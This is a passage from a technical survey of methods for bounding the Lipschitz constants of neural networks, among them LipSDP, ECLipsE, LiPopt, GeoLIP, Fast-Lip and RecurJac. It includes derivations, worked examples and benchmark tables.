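With more hidden layers, the proof uses one weighted inequality for each. If Δh_k is the change in the output of hidden layer k, and Δh₀ = Δx, the term for layer k is

2 Δh_kᵀ T_k (W_{k−1}Δh_{k−1} − Δh_k) ≥ 0

The sum of these terms replaces the single term in the earlier condition, and W_ℓΔh_ℓ replaces W₁Δh. The matrix now has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit. A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units each gives a matrix with 1,084 rows.

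Xu and Sivaranjani calculate that for n layers of m units, the computation needed to solve LipSDP-Neuron grows like n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by about 16. On a 9-core computer, Fazlyab and colleagues solved LipSDP-Neuron in 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and in 12 minutes for one with 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took 3 seconds and 8 minutes on the same networks.

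For deeper networks, one can split the network into short pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the bounds. For a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each, this took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. The result is still an upper bound, but multiplying brings back the looseness of the product bound at each join between pieces.

On networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to over 97% accuracy, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds than K1 and SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues add that their bounds almost coincide with the true constant, but they base this on using the norm of W_ℓ···W₁W₀, the Jacobian with every unit on, as a lower bound on the constant. There may be no input that turns every unit on, so this norm can exceed the true constant, as it does for the earlier example ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1). The norm is a lower limit on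 the bounds that any method can prove from the weights and the slope restriction alone. Their results therefore show that LipSDP comes close to that limit on these networks, but the limit may be well above the true constant.

### Splitting the matrix without losing tightness

Most of the large matrix is zero, because each layer's inequality involves only that layer and the one before it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to replace the large constraint with many small ones, without changing the optimal bound. This works because a matrix with such a pattern satisfies the semidefinite condition exactly when it is a sum of small matrices that each cover neighbouring layers and each satisfy the condition. The method also allowed weights in T that couple different units, which repeats the error of LipSDP-Network, so only its version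 with a diagonal T is valid.

Smaller constraints don't always save time, because the solver has to compute how to divide the large matrix among them. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) found that one large constraint was faster for networks of up to eight layers, and one constraint per layer was faster for deeper ones. For 32 layers of 64 units, using four groups of eight layers was fastest. All groupings gave the same bound.

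This kind of splitting helps with depth but not with width, because each layer's constraint still grows with the number of units in that layer. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) describes this as an open difficulty for networks that are both deep and wide.

### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithm ECLipsE goes through the network once, from input to output, and chooses each layer's weights before moving to the next layer, rather than solving for all the weights together.

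Kuang and colleagues give a helpful way to understand it. At every layer, the algorithm measures differences with a quadratic length vᵀMv, where M is a matrix that changes from layer to layer. The matrices are chosen so that this length never grows on the way through the network. At the input, M₀ is the identity, so the quadratic length is the squared Euclidean length. After choosing a positive diagonal matrix Λ for hidden layer k, the algorithm computes

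M_k = Λ − ¼ ΛFΛ, where F = W_{k−1} M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_{k−1}ᵀ

To see why the length can't grow, let u be the difference entering the layer and v the difference leaving it:

1. The slope restriction gives vᵀΛv ≤ vᵀΛW_{k−1}u.
2. Completing the square gives vᵀΛW_{k−1}u ≤ uᵀM_{k−1}u + ¼ vᵀΛFΛv.
3. Moving the last term to the left leaves vᵀM_kv ≤ uᵀM_{k−1}u.

At the last layer, the algorithm finds the smallest ρ for which ‖W_ℓv‖² ≤ ρ · vᵀM_ℓv for every v. Chaining the inequalities shows that √ρ is an upper bound on the network's L2 Lipschitz constant. Each layer's M passes on information about which directions matter, so the algorithm never multiplies the layers' constants together.

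ECLipsE chooses Λ by solving a small SDP that includes the next layer's weights. The SDP leaves out the weights of later layers, so the choices of Λ may not be the best combination for the whole network. The small network has only one hidden layer, so no weights are left out, and ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron, 2.25.

ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula instead of an SDP. It sets Λ to the identity times 2/‖F‖, where ‖F‖ is the spectral norm of F. For the small network this gives a bound of 2.70. The amount of computation grows like nm³, compared with nm⁴ for ECLipsE.

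Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random networks with 4 inputs and 1 output, on a laptop with a 15-minute time limit. The table gives each bound divided by the product bound, with the time in brackets.

| Layers × units | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.84 (15 s) | 0.84 (8 s) | 0.92 (10 s) | 0.92 (0.02 s) |
| 20 × 80 | 0.76 (303 s) | 0.77 (28 s) | 0.88 (125 s) | 0.88 (0.05 s) |
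| 50 × 20 | 0.38 (83 s) | 0.38 (17 s) | 0.62 (24 s) | 0.62 (0.01 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 0.53 (499 s) | 0.53 (28 s) | 0.73 (216 s) | 0.74 (0.04 s) |
| 100 × 100 | unfinished | 0.61 (189 s) | unfinished | 0.78 (0.19 s) |

ECLipsE's bounds are within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's are within about 1% of LipSDP-Layer's, so computing the bound layer by layer loosens it very little. Using one weight per layer instead of one per unit loosens it much more, raising the bound by more than 60% for networks with 50 layers of 20 units.

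Width still limits ECLipsE. With 50 layers, it took 23 minutes at 200 units per layer and didn't finish within 30 minutes at 300. ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 units per layer in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product.

These ratios depend heavily on how the random weights were drawn. In Pauli and colleagues' random networks, with 32 units per layer, the SDP bound was close to zero as a fraction of the product when the network had more than eight layers. In a 20-layer network with 40 units per layer from Xu and Sivaranjani, it was 0.71 of the product. Neither set of ratios is a good guide to trained networks.

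K1 also appears to be less accurate than the experiments suggest. Xu and Sivaranjani call it the most accurate method for small networks, but in all 18 networks for which they report a K1 value, that value is almost exactly half the LipSDP-Layer value. Two different formulas are unlikely to give such a constant ratio, so a missing factor of 2 in the code for K1 is the more likely explanation.

### Better formulas for the layer weights

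ECLipsE-Fast uses one choice of Λ, but any positive diagonal Λ gives a valid bound as long as 4Λ⁻¹ − F has only positive eigenvalues. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* uses this freedom to derive four families of formulas, each with an adjustable number c.

The simplest formula, ECLipsE-SN, multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's Λ by a c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC gives each unit its own weight, 2c divided by the sum of absolute values in that unit's row of F, and needs no spectral norm for the hidden layers. For the small network, ECLipsE-GC gives a bound of 2.52 with c = 1 and about 2.36 with c = 1.45, both lower than the best possible LipSDP-Layer bound of 2.57. A third formula, ECLipsE-GCS, rescales F before taking the row sums. The fourth, ECLipsE-Shift, treats the diagonal of F separately and takes the spectral norm of the rest.

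The best formula depends on the network. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave a bound of 18.79, ECLipsE-SN with c = 1.3 gave 17.40, and ECLipsE-Shift gave 17.32. On the deep random networks, ECLipsE-SN did worse with c = 1.3 than with c = 1, and ECLipsE-GC did best. For 100 layers of 100 units, ECLipsE-GC lowered the bound from 74.6 to 67.6, compared with 57.7 for ECLipsE and 95.3 for the product. Since every formula gives a valid upper bound, we can try them all with several values of c and keep the smallest bound.

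Because c can be chosen, ECLipsE-Fast also tolerates most underestimates from power iteration. Underestimating ‖F‖ by 3% at a hidden layer is the same as choosing c ≈ 1.03, which is still valid. Only the norm in the last step has to be exact or rounded up.

### EP-LipSDP: eigenvalues instead of a constraint

SDP solvers usually need a lot of memory because they repeatedly factorize large matrices. EP-LipSDP (2024) turns the matrix constraint into a penalty on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Wang, Seiler and colleagues explain in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) that this keeps LipSDP's optimal bound while allowing gradient-like methods that need much less memory.

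It works because we can repair a T that violates the constraint. Suppose the matrix's largest eigenvalue is e > 0. The same argument as before then proves

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² + e · (‖Δx‖² + ‖Δh₁‖² + … + ‖Δh_ℓ‖²)

The layers' norms limit how large each Δh_k can be, so the sum in brackets is at most C‖Δx‖² with

C = 1 + ‖W₀‖² + ‖W₀‖²‖W₁‖² + …

and one term for each hidden layer. So √(ρ + Ce) is a valid bound for any T with nonnegative weights, and minimizing ρ + Ce gives the LipSDP optimum.

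The bound is therefore valid even if the optimizer stops early, but it can be very loose, because C multiplies any remaining violation and may be enormous in a deep network. Xu and Sivaranjani tested an implementation called LipDiff on two data-centre GPUs. For 20 layers of 80 units, it took 22 seconds and returned 1.7 times the product bound. For 30 layers it returned 156 times the product bound, and for 50 layers of 40 units about 2.6 million times. Starting the optimizer from the T that proves the product bound, and keeping the best value found, would ensure a result no worse than the product bound.

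### Convolutions, skip connections and sorting

LipSDP can treat a convolution as one large matrix, but the SDP then needs too much memory for all but tiny networks. Pauli and colleagues avoid building this matrix by using an idea from control theory, which describes a system by a state that is updated step by step. They treat a convolution as a scan over the image, with the recent pixels as the state. Their method, GLipSDP, uses the same matrix to measure differences at every pixel, so the size of its constraints depends on the number of channels and the kernel size, not on the image size.

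GLipSDP gives the same bound as LipSDP for fully connected networks and a somewhat looser one for convolutions. It also covers skip connections, average-pooling and max-pooling. The table shows some results for trained networks, where the lower bound is empirical.

| Network | Lower bound | GLipSDP | Product bound | GLipSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual, fully connected | 13.3 | 13.6 | 26.0 | 4 min |
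| 18-layer residual, convolutional | 15.3 | 101 | 343 | 1.5 min |
| 4 convolutions, 3 fully connected layers | 5.1 | 22.2 (split) | 55.2 | 4 h |
| 6 convolutions, 2 fully connected layers | 31.1 | 1,273 (split) | 2,057 | 7.5 h |

The method gave a tight bound for the first network. Bounding that network in pieces took only 4 seconds but gave a looser bound of 24.4, barely below the product. In the other three rows, the true constant could be anywhere in a wide range. For the last network, LipLT, a method that needs no optimization, gave an upper bound of 787, which is tighter than GLipSDP's.

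Activations that sort their inputs, such as MaxMin, don't act on each entry separately, so the slope restriction doesn't apply to them. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) replaces it with two facts about sorting. Sorting two groups of numbers never increases the Euclidean distance between them, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. Both give quadratic inequalities in Δz and Δh, so the rest of the argument still applies.

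### Blindness to biases

The biases cancel in the first step of the derivation and don't appear after that. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026), which applies the SDP to a network that models power grids, also points this out. A LipSDP bound therefore holds for every network with the same weights, whatever its biases, even if each unit has a different activation function, as long as all slopes lie between 0 and 1. This means the bound can't be smaller than the largest Lipschitz constant among all these networks.

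Kuang and colleagues construct networks whose Lipschitz constant depends heavily on the biases. Each network has one input and an even number d of ReLU units, with input weights of 1 and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. If every bias is 1, the units cancel in pairs, so the output is always 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases of the units with output weight 1 are changed to −1, only the units with output weight −1 are active between x = −1 and x = 1. The slope is −d/2 there and 0 elsewhere, so the Lipschitz constant is d/2.

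LipSDP gives the same bound in both cases because the weights are the same. Setting every tᵢ to d/2 shows that this bound is exactly d/2, half of the product bound d. With 100 units, LipSDP gives 50, which is exact for the second set of biases, but the true Lipschitz constant for the first set is 0.

Other activations have the same problem. Kuang and colleagues use pairs of tanh units that cancel when their biases are equal. Shifting one bias in each pair by 1 raises the constant from 0 to at least 0.58 times the number of pairs. For sine units with slopes between −1 and 1, changing the biases can move the constant from 0 to the product bound. The looseness can be on the order of the width in each layer, so it can grow exponentially with depth.

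Besides the biases, LipSDP's inequalities leave out the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. LipSDP therefore still gives a bound of a million for the earlier example of a dead unit, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

Kuang and colleagues built these networks by hand, and training may rarely produce such perfect cancellation. For the trained abalone ReLU network, the SDP bound nearly equalled the exact constant, so the biases made almost no difference. For networks too large for exact methods, there is usually no way to tell how much of the gap between an SDP bound and a sampled lower bound comes from the biases.

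One remedy is to restrict the inputs to a bounded region. The biases then help determine which units stay on or off throughout the region, so the SDP can use a narrower range of slopes for those units, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) does. For bounds over all inputs, Kuang and colleagues cite work by Biertümpfel and co-authors (2026) that combines the SDP with an exponential-time algorithm to reduce some of these weaknesses.

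## Optimization bounds for the L∞ and L1 norms

LipSDP bounds the L2 constant, and for a network with d inputs and one output, √d times an L2 bound is a valid L∞ bound. The conversion is tight only when all entries of the gradient have the same absolute value. If only one entry is nonzero, the gradient's L1 norm equals its L2 norm, and the converted bound is too large by a factor of √d. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, that factor is 28.

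Trained networks fall somewhere in between. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* compares the conversion with a semidefinite program for the L∞ constant itself, on MNIST networks with MaxMin activations. These are four of the 13 networks, with the time for the direct bound in brackets:

| Hidden layers × units | Sampled lower bound | Direct L∞ bound | Converted L2 bound | Product bound |
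|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 142 | 203 (94 s) | 633 | 543 |
| 1 × 128 | 668 | 1,059 (236 s) | 1,984 | 4,889 |
| 7 × 256 | 1,845 | 9,256 (769 s) | 17,978 | 1.1 billion |
| 17 × 128 | 686 | 196,890 (331 s) | 679,590 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Across all 13 networks, the converted bound was 1.7 to 3.5 times the direct one. That is much less than 28, but for the smallest network it was enough to make the converted bound worse than the plain product.

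### The gradient norm as a polynomial

Direct methods start from the definition of the dual norm. The sum of the absolute entries of a gradient g is the largest value of g · t over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. In the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with activation slopes s₁ and s₂, the quantity to maximize is

p = s₁(t₁ + 2t₂) + s₂(t₁ − t₂)

*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) calls p the norm-gradient polynomial. Its degree is the number of hidden layers plus one. If every slope can take any value between 0 and 1, the maximum of p is the bound K from the discussion of K1 to K4. For the small network, this maximum is 3, reached when all four variables equal 1. Finding the maximum is NP-hard in general, so practical methods compute a provable upper bound on p instead.

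### LiPopt: proving a bound with products

A number λ is a valid bound if λ − p is never negative. LiPopt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, proves this by writing λ − p as a sum of terms that obviously can't be negative. First, the substitution t₁ = 2a − 1 and t₂ = 2b − 1 puts every variable between 0 and 1. Any product of factors like a and 1 − a is then at least 0. For the small network, one such sum is

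3 − p = 2s₁(1 − a) + 2s₁(1 − b) + 2s₂(1 − a) + 2b(1 − s₁) + 2(1 − b)(1 − s₂) + (1 − s₁)

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity, which proves that the L∞ constant is at most 3. This is also its exact value.

To find such a sum, LiPopt assigns an unknown nonnegative weight to every product of degree at most k and requires the coefficients on both sides to match. These requirements are linear in the weights and λ, so minimizing λ is a linear program. The value of k must be at least the degree of p. Increasing k allows more products, so the bound cannot rise, and it approaches K as k grows.

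The amount of computation rises steeply with k. With 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, there are about 1.6 million products of degree up to 2 and more than 900 million of degree up to 3. LiPopt needs fewer products when some connections in the network are missing. It forms one group of variables for each unit in the last hidden layer and only multiplies variables from the same group. Each group contains that unit and all the inputs and earlier units that feed into it. The groups are small in convolutional networks and in networks with most of their weights removed. Leaving out products may loosen the bound but can't make it invalid.

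Latorre and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, after pruning 95% of the weights without losing test accuracy. For the score of the digit 8, they obtained these values:

| Method | L∞ value |
|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

The degree-4 bound is therefore at most 5% above the true constant. The semidefinite relaxation in the table replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. This relaxation doesn't benefit from missing connections, so LiPopt performs better relative to it as networks get larger and sparser.

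### Encoding the ReLU derivative

LiPopt can't go below K, which counts activation patterns that no input produces. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, exclude these patterns by tying each unit's slope u to its input z:

u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0

The first condition makes u either 0 or 1. The second makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Similar conditions describe the ReLU's output, and the biases enter through z. In the earlier example ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), both units can no longer be on together, because that would require x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1. The maximum is therefore the true constant, 1, instead of 2.

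Chen and colleagues bound this maximum with a hierarchy of semidefinite programs developed by their co-author Jean-Bernard Lasserre. Its proofs use squares of polynomials where LiPopt uses products of x and 1 − x. The second level of the hierarchy is usually much tighter than the first, but it is far too large for a network with hundreds of inputs. Splitting the variables into small groups doesn't work directly, because each z depends on all the inputs. The paper's compromise, HR-2, applies the second level only within small groups, such as one unit's u and z, and enforces the equations that link the groups at the first level. HR-1 uses the first level throughout. Both give valid upper bounds, because weakening the conditions cannot lower a maximum.

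The table compares the methods on single random networks, with solver times in brackets. The layer sizes start with the inputs and leave out the single output.

| Layer sizes | Connections | Sampled lower bound | HR | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | few | 1.05 | 1.45 (3 s) | 1.55 (2 s) | 1.43 (128 s) |
| 80, 80 | many | 1.86 | 2.68 (10 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory |
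| 40, 40, 10 | few | 0.20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (4 s) | 0.29 (322 s) |
| 40, 40, 10 | many | 0.62 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6 s) | out of memory |

The first two rows use HR-2 and the last two use HR-1. LiPopt does best when there are few connections and enough memory for degree 4. With many connections, the semidefinite method gives clearly smaller bounds, though with two hidden layers they are still more than three times the sampled value.

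On an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, LiPopt ran out of memory at degree 3. HR-2 gave an upper bound of 14.56 in 3.4 hours, while the first level alone gave 17.85 in 48 minutes. Sampling gave a lower bound of 9.69. Chen and colleagues call these bounds global, but they restricted every input to between −10 and 10 for numerical reasons, so the bounds are proven only for that region. It includes every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

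### One hidden layer: signs and unit vectors

None of these methods comes with a limit on how far its bound can exceed K. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives such a limit for networks with one hidden layer.

Let A be the matrix whose column j is hidden unit j's input weights multiplied by its output weight. The gradient is then the sum of the columns of A, each multiplied by its unit's slope. At the maximum, every tᵢ is −1 or 1 and every slope is 0 or 1, so we can write slope j as (1 + rⱼ)/2, where rⱼ is also −1 or 1. This gives

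K = the largest value of ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ tᵢ(rⱼ + r₀)

where the sum runs over all inputs i and units j. The extra sign r₀ stands for the number 1. It can be free, because flipping every sign at once leaves all the products unchanged. The problem is now to choose signs that maximize a sum of products of two signs.

The relaxation replaces every sign by a unit vector and every product by a dot product. Signs are the special case where all the vectors lie on one line, so the new maximum can't be smaller than K. It is also easy to compute. The dot products of a set of vectors form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and every such matrix arises this way, so the relaxed problem is a semidefinite program. An inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s limits how much the maximum can grow:

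K ≤ semidefinite bound ≤ K_G · K

K_G, called Grothendieck's constant, is the same for matrices of every size. Its exact value is unknown, but it is less than 1.783.

The guarantee requires one hidden layer, one output and activation slopes between 0 and 1. It is also relative to K, which can be far above the true constant when the biases rule out some activation patterns, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that no efficient algorithm can approximate the true constant well. But if the hidden units' input weight vectors are linearly independent, each activation pattern occurs for some input, so for a ReLU network K is the exact global constant. Linear independence is likely in a trained network with more inputs than hidden units.

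For the small network, the semidefinite bound is 3.18, or 1.06 times K. LiPopt's proof gave exactly 3, so the semidefinite bound isn't always tighter.

The same relaxation has a ratio of √(π/2), about 1.253, when the Euclidean length replaces the sum of absolute entries. Wang and colleagues show that this L2 relaxation is the dual program of LipSDP-Neuron and has the same optimal value. So for one hidden layer and one output, the LipSDP-Neuron bound is at most about 25% above the L2 version of K.

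Both ratios are probably the best possible. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that, for the matrix problems behind these relaxations, improving on √(π/2) is NP-hard and improving on K_G is NP-hard under the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate. Both results carry over to K because a network that contains every hidden unit twice, with opposite output weights, reproduces the matrix problem exactly.

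### Deeper networks

For more hidden layers, Wang and colleagues adapt LipSDP's proof. They look for a number L, weights μⱼ ≥ 0 for the inputs and diagonal matrices T_k with nonnegative entries for the hidden layers, such that

2W_ℓΔh_ℓ − 2L + Σ μⱼ(1 − Δxⱼ²) + 2 Σ Δh_kᵀ T_k (W_{k−1}Δh_{k−1} − Δh_k) ≤ 0

for all possible values of the differences. If two inputs differ by at most 1 in every entry, both sums are at least 0, so the output change W_ℓΔh_ℓ is at most L. Inputs farther apart can be joined by several steps of this size, so L bounds the L∞ constant.

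Setting all the μⱼ equal reproduces the converted bound, which is √d times the LipSDP bound. The best choice of weights therefore never gives a looser bound than conversion, and it gives a tighter one when some inputs matter more than others. In the small network, equal weights are optimal, so the bound of 3.18 is √2 times the LipSDP bound of 2.25.

Wang and colleagues tested their implementation, GeoLIP, on fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, again using the score for the digit 8. Times are averages per digit.

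| Hidden layers × units | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | LiPopt, degree 2 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 175 | 185 (22 s) | 259 (26 min) | 579 |
| 1 × 256 | 307 | 425 (71 s) | 1,012 (45 min) | 2,697 |
| 2 × 64 | 312 | 529 (121 s) | – | 9,024 |
| 7 × 64 | 1,131 | 8,327 (330 s) | – | 82 million |

For the networks with 8 and 16 hidden units, checking every activation pattern showed that GeoLIP's bound was only about 6% above K. LiPopt would have given smaller bounds at degree 3, but Wang and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 200 hours even with 8 hidden units. The dashes mark networks where LiPopt needs degree 3 or more.

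GeoLIP's advantage over the product bound grows quickly with depth, but so does its gap to the sampled value. With seven hidden layers, the true constant could be anywhere between 1,131 and 8,327. The 2022 paper left open whether the method has a guaranteed ratio for deeper networks.

### The L1 constant and several outputs

For a single output, the L1 constant is the largest absolute partial derivative, so we can bound each input's partial derivative separately and keep the largest bound. This removes the vector t and lowers the degree of the polynomial by one.

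With one hidden layer, the one-pass calculation gives the L1 constant when the output weights are positive. If the weights can have either sign, the same calculation gives K, which may exceed the true constant. Wang and colleagues warn that K can be much harder to approximate for Lp input norms with p below 2, but L1 is an exception for networks with one hidden layer.

With two hidden layers, each partial derivative is a sum of products of two slopes. The relaxation with unit vectors still has the ratio K_G, but it requires solving one semidefinite program per input.

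LipSDP can handle any depth if we keep only one column of the first weight matrix, which makes the network a function of one input. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms are equal for a single input. Holding the other inputs fixed only changes the biases, which LipSDP does not use, so the bound is valid for any values of those inputs. An MNIST network would need 784 such programs, one for each input. Running LipSDP once on the whole network takes less computation and also bounds the L1 constant of a single-output network, since that constant is never larger than the L2 constant.

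The L∞ constant of a network with several outputs is the largest of the L∞ constants of its individual outputs, so ten outputs take ten runs. For the L1 constant, we can transpose the weight matrices and reverse their order. This transposes every candidate Jacobian, and the L1 norm of a matrix equals the L∞ norm of its transpose. The L∞ methods that bound K therefore apply to the reversed network, with one run for each original input.

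For a classifier, the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Chen and colleagues bounded all 45 differences between the ten scores of their MNIST network, for inputs between −2 and 2. The bounds ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. Adding the bounds for two individual scores would also give a valid bound, but it would ignore any shared changes that cancel in the difference.

### Larger networks

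Memory is the main obstacle to using these programs on large image classifiers. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the eigenvalue penalty of EP-LipSDP to compute L2 bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a large image dataset. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* suggests that the same idea could speed up its programs, which include the L∞ case.

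The repair step behind the penalty also works for L∞. Every |Δxⱼ| is at most 1, so the squared length of Δx is at most d, and the layers' norms then limit the size of every Δh_k. A small violation of the matrix constraint therefore adds a known amount to the bound. This amount grows with d and the layers' norms, so the optimizer has to make the violation very small before the bound is useful. For networks where this is too slow, we can use the smaller of K3 and a converted L2 bound.

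## Local constants around a given input

A global Lipschitz constant bounds how steep the network is anywhere in the input space. Within a small ball around one input, many ReLU units have pre-activations too far from zero to change sign, so only a few activation patterns can occur. The local constant can therefore be far below the global one.

The network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has different local constants around different inputs. On an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (3, 1), the first unit's input stays between 3.5 and 6.5 and the second's between 1 and 3, so both units stay on and the gradient is (2, 1) throughout. The L1, L2 and L∞ constants are therefore 2, √5 and 3. These equal the global constants because the network is nowhere steeper under any of the three norms. On a ball of the same size around (−3, 0), both units stay off, so the output is always 0 and all three constants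 are 0.

### Which units can switch

In larger networks, the first step is to find a range for every unit's input over the ball. For a first-layer unit with weights w and an L∞ ball of radius ε, the range is the unit's input at the centre plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For balls in other norms, the dual norm of w replaces that sum.

Interval arithmetic extends this to deeper layers by combining the extremes of the earlier ranges, but it ignores that units share inputs. Suppose a second-layer unit receives h₁ − h₂ − 1, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the small network's two units. On the ball around (3, 1), h₁ − h₂ equals 3x₂, so the true range is 0.5 to 3.5 and the unit is always on. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.5 to 4.5, which cannot rule out the unit switching off.

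Linear bounds keep track of shared inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bound each undecided unit between two parallel lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Units that stay on or off are already linear. Substituting these expressions back through the layers bounds each deeper unit's input above and below by linear functions of x. The dual norm then gives the extremes of these functions over the ball.

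### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

The same 2018 paper introduced Fast-Lip, which uses these ranges to bound the Jacobian. With one hidden layer, its bound is like the one LipBaB computes for a single region. Undecided units give each partial derivative a range of possible values. Fast-Lip takes the largest absolute value in each range and computes the norm of the resulting vector.

If the ball around (3, 1) grows to radius 1.5, the first unit stays on, but the second unit's input now ranges from −1 to 5. Both partial derivatives lie between 1 and 2, so Fast-Lip uses the vector (2, 2) and gives an L∞ bound of 4. The true constant is 3, because the gradient is either (2, 1) or (1, 2).

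For deeper networks, Fast-Lip passes ranges of derivatives from layer to layer, and the bounds get looser along the way. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reduces this looseness by using the signs of the derivatives. Suppose two first-layer units, with input weights 3 and 2, are always on, and a single undecided second-layer unit receives the difference of their outputs. If that unit has slope s, the derivative of its output with respect to the network's input is 3s − 2s = s, which is at most 1.

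An interval method that works back from the output, which is faster when there are few outputs, finds that the derivative is between 0 and 1 with respect to one first-layer unit and between −1 and 0 with respect to the other. Combining the extremes gives a bound of 3. RecurJac uses the fact that neither derivative can change sign. The signs determine the worst-case slope for each first-layer unit, so the algorithm can fix the slopes and merge the weights before computing the bound. The merged weight is 3 − 2 = 1, and the bound is 1. Merging removes a layer, and RecurJac repeats the procedure on the shallower network.

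For the L∞ constant, RecurJac also adds up all the partial derivatives with known signs before bounding the total. In the small network on the ball of radius 1.5, both partial derivatives are positive and their sum is 3 + s(1 − 1), where s is the second unit's slope. The s terms cancel, so the bound is exactly 3.

For a network with H layers, RecurJac takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a ten-layer image classifier with up to 2,048 units per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. Running RecurJac forward from the inputs sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but took between one and five hours. On small balls, RecurJac's bounds were up to a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. RecurJac also handles tanh and sigmoid, but it assumes the activation function's slope is never negative, which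 rules out GELU and Swish.

### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

RecurJac still uses intervals when a derivative's sign is unknown. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces those intervals with linear bounds. It uses Clarke's generalized Jacobian, so its bounds also cover points where the network is not differentiable.

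Let J be the derivative of the output with respect to one hidden unit's output, and suppose J lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Backpropagating through an undecided unit multiplies J by a slope s between 0 and 1. RecurJac bounds sJ only by L and U. A tighter upper limit is ReLU(J), because sJ can't exceed J when J is positive or 0 when J is negative. A straight line from 0 at J = L to U at J = U lies on or above this limit. A second line, from L at J = L to 0 at J = U, bounds sJ from below. If L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the two lines are 1.5 apart, while RecurJac's limits are 3 apart.

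Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines give tighter bounds here. They treat the absolute values in the L∞ norm similarly, then substitute the linear bounds layer by layer until only the last layer's fixed weights remain.

If time allows, the method can branch on undecided units, as LipBaB does. LipBaB starts each case from a looser bound because it uses interval bounds.

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs. For each method, they averaged the L∞ bounds over small balls around 100 test images.

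| Network | RecurJac | Linear bounds | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 1,091 (0.2 s) | 688 (5 s) | 397 (52 s) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 12,515 (115 s) | 5,473 (8 s) | 5,459 (60 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 12.5 million | 1.05 million (30 s) | – |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 714,189 | 25,096 (137 s) | – |

On the first network, LipBaB reached 948 in about a minute, while LipMIP had proved only a bound of 14,219 when it was stopped after two minutes. Branching helped a lot on this network but hardly at all on the convolutional one, probably because a minute allows only a small fraction of the necessary splits. The true constants of these networks are unknown, and a bound of a million has little practical use even if it is twelve times smaller than RecurJac's. Shi and colleagues add that the method still cannot handle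 networks with tens of convolutional layers, and that it may be much looser for the L2 constant because it bounds each entry separately.

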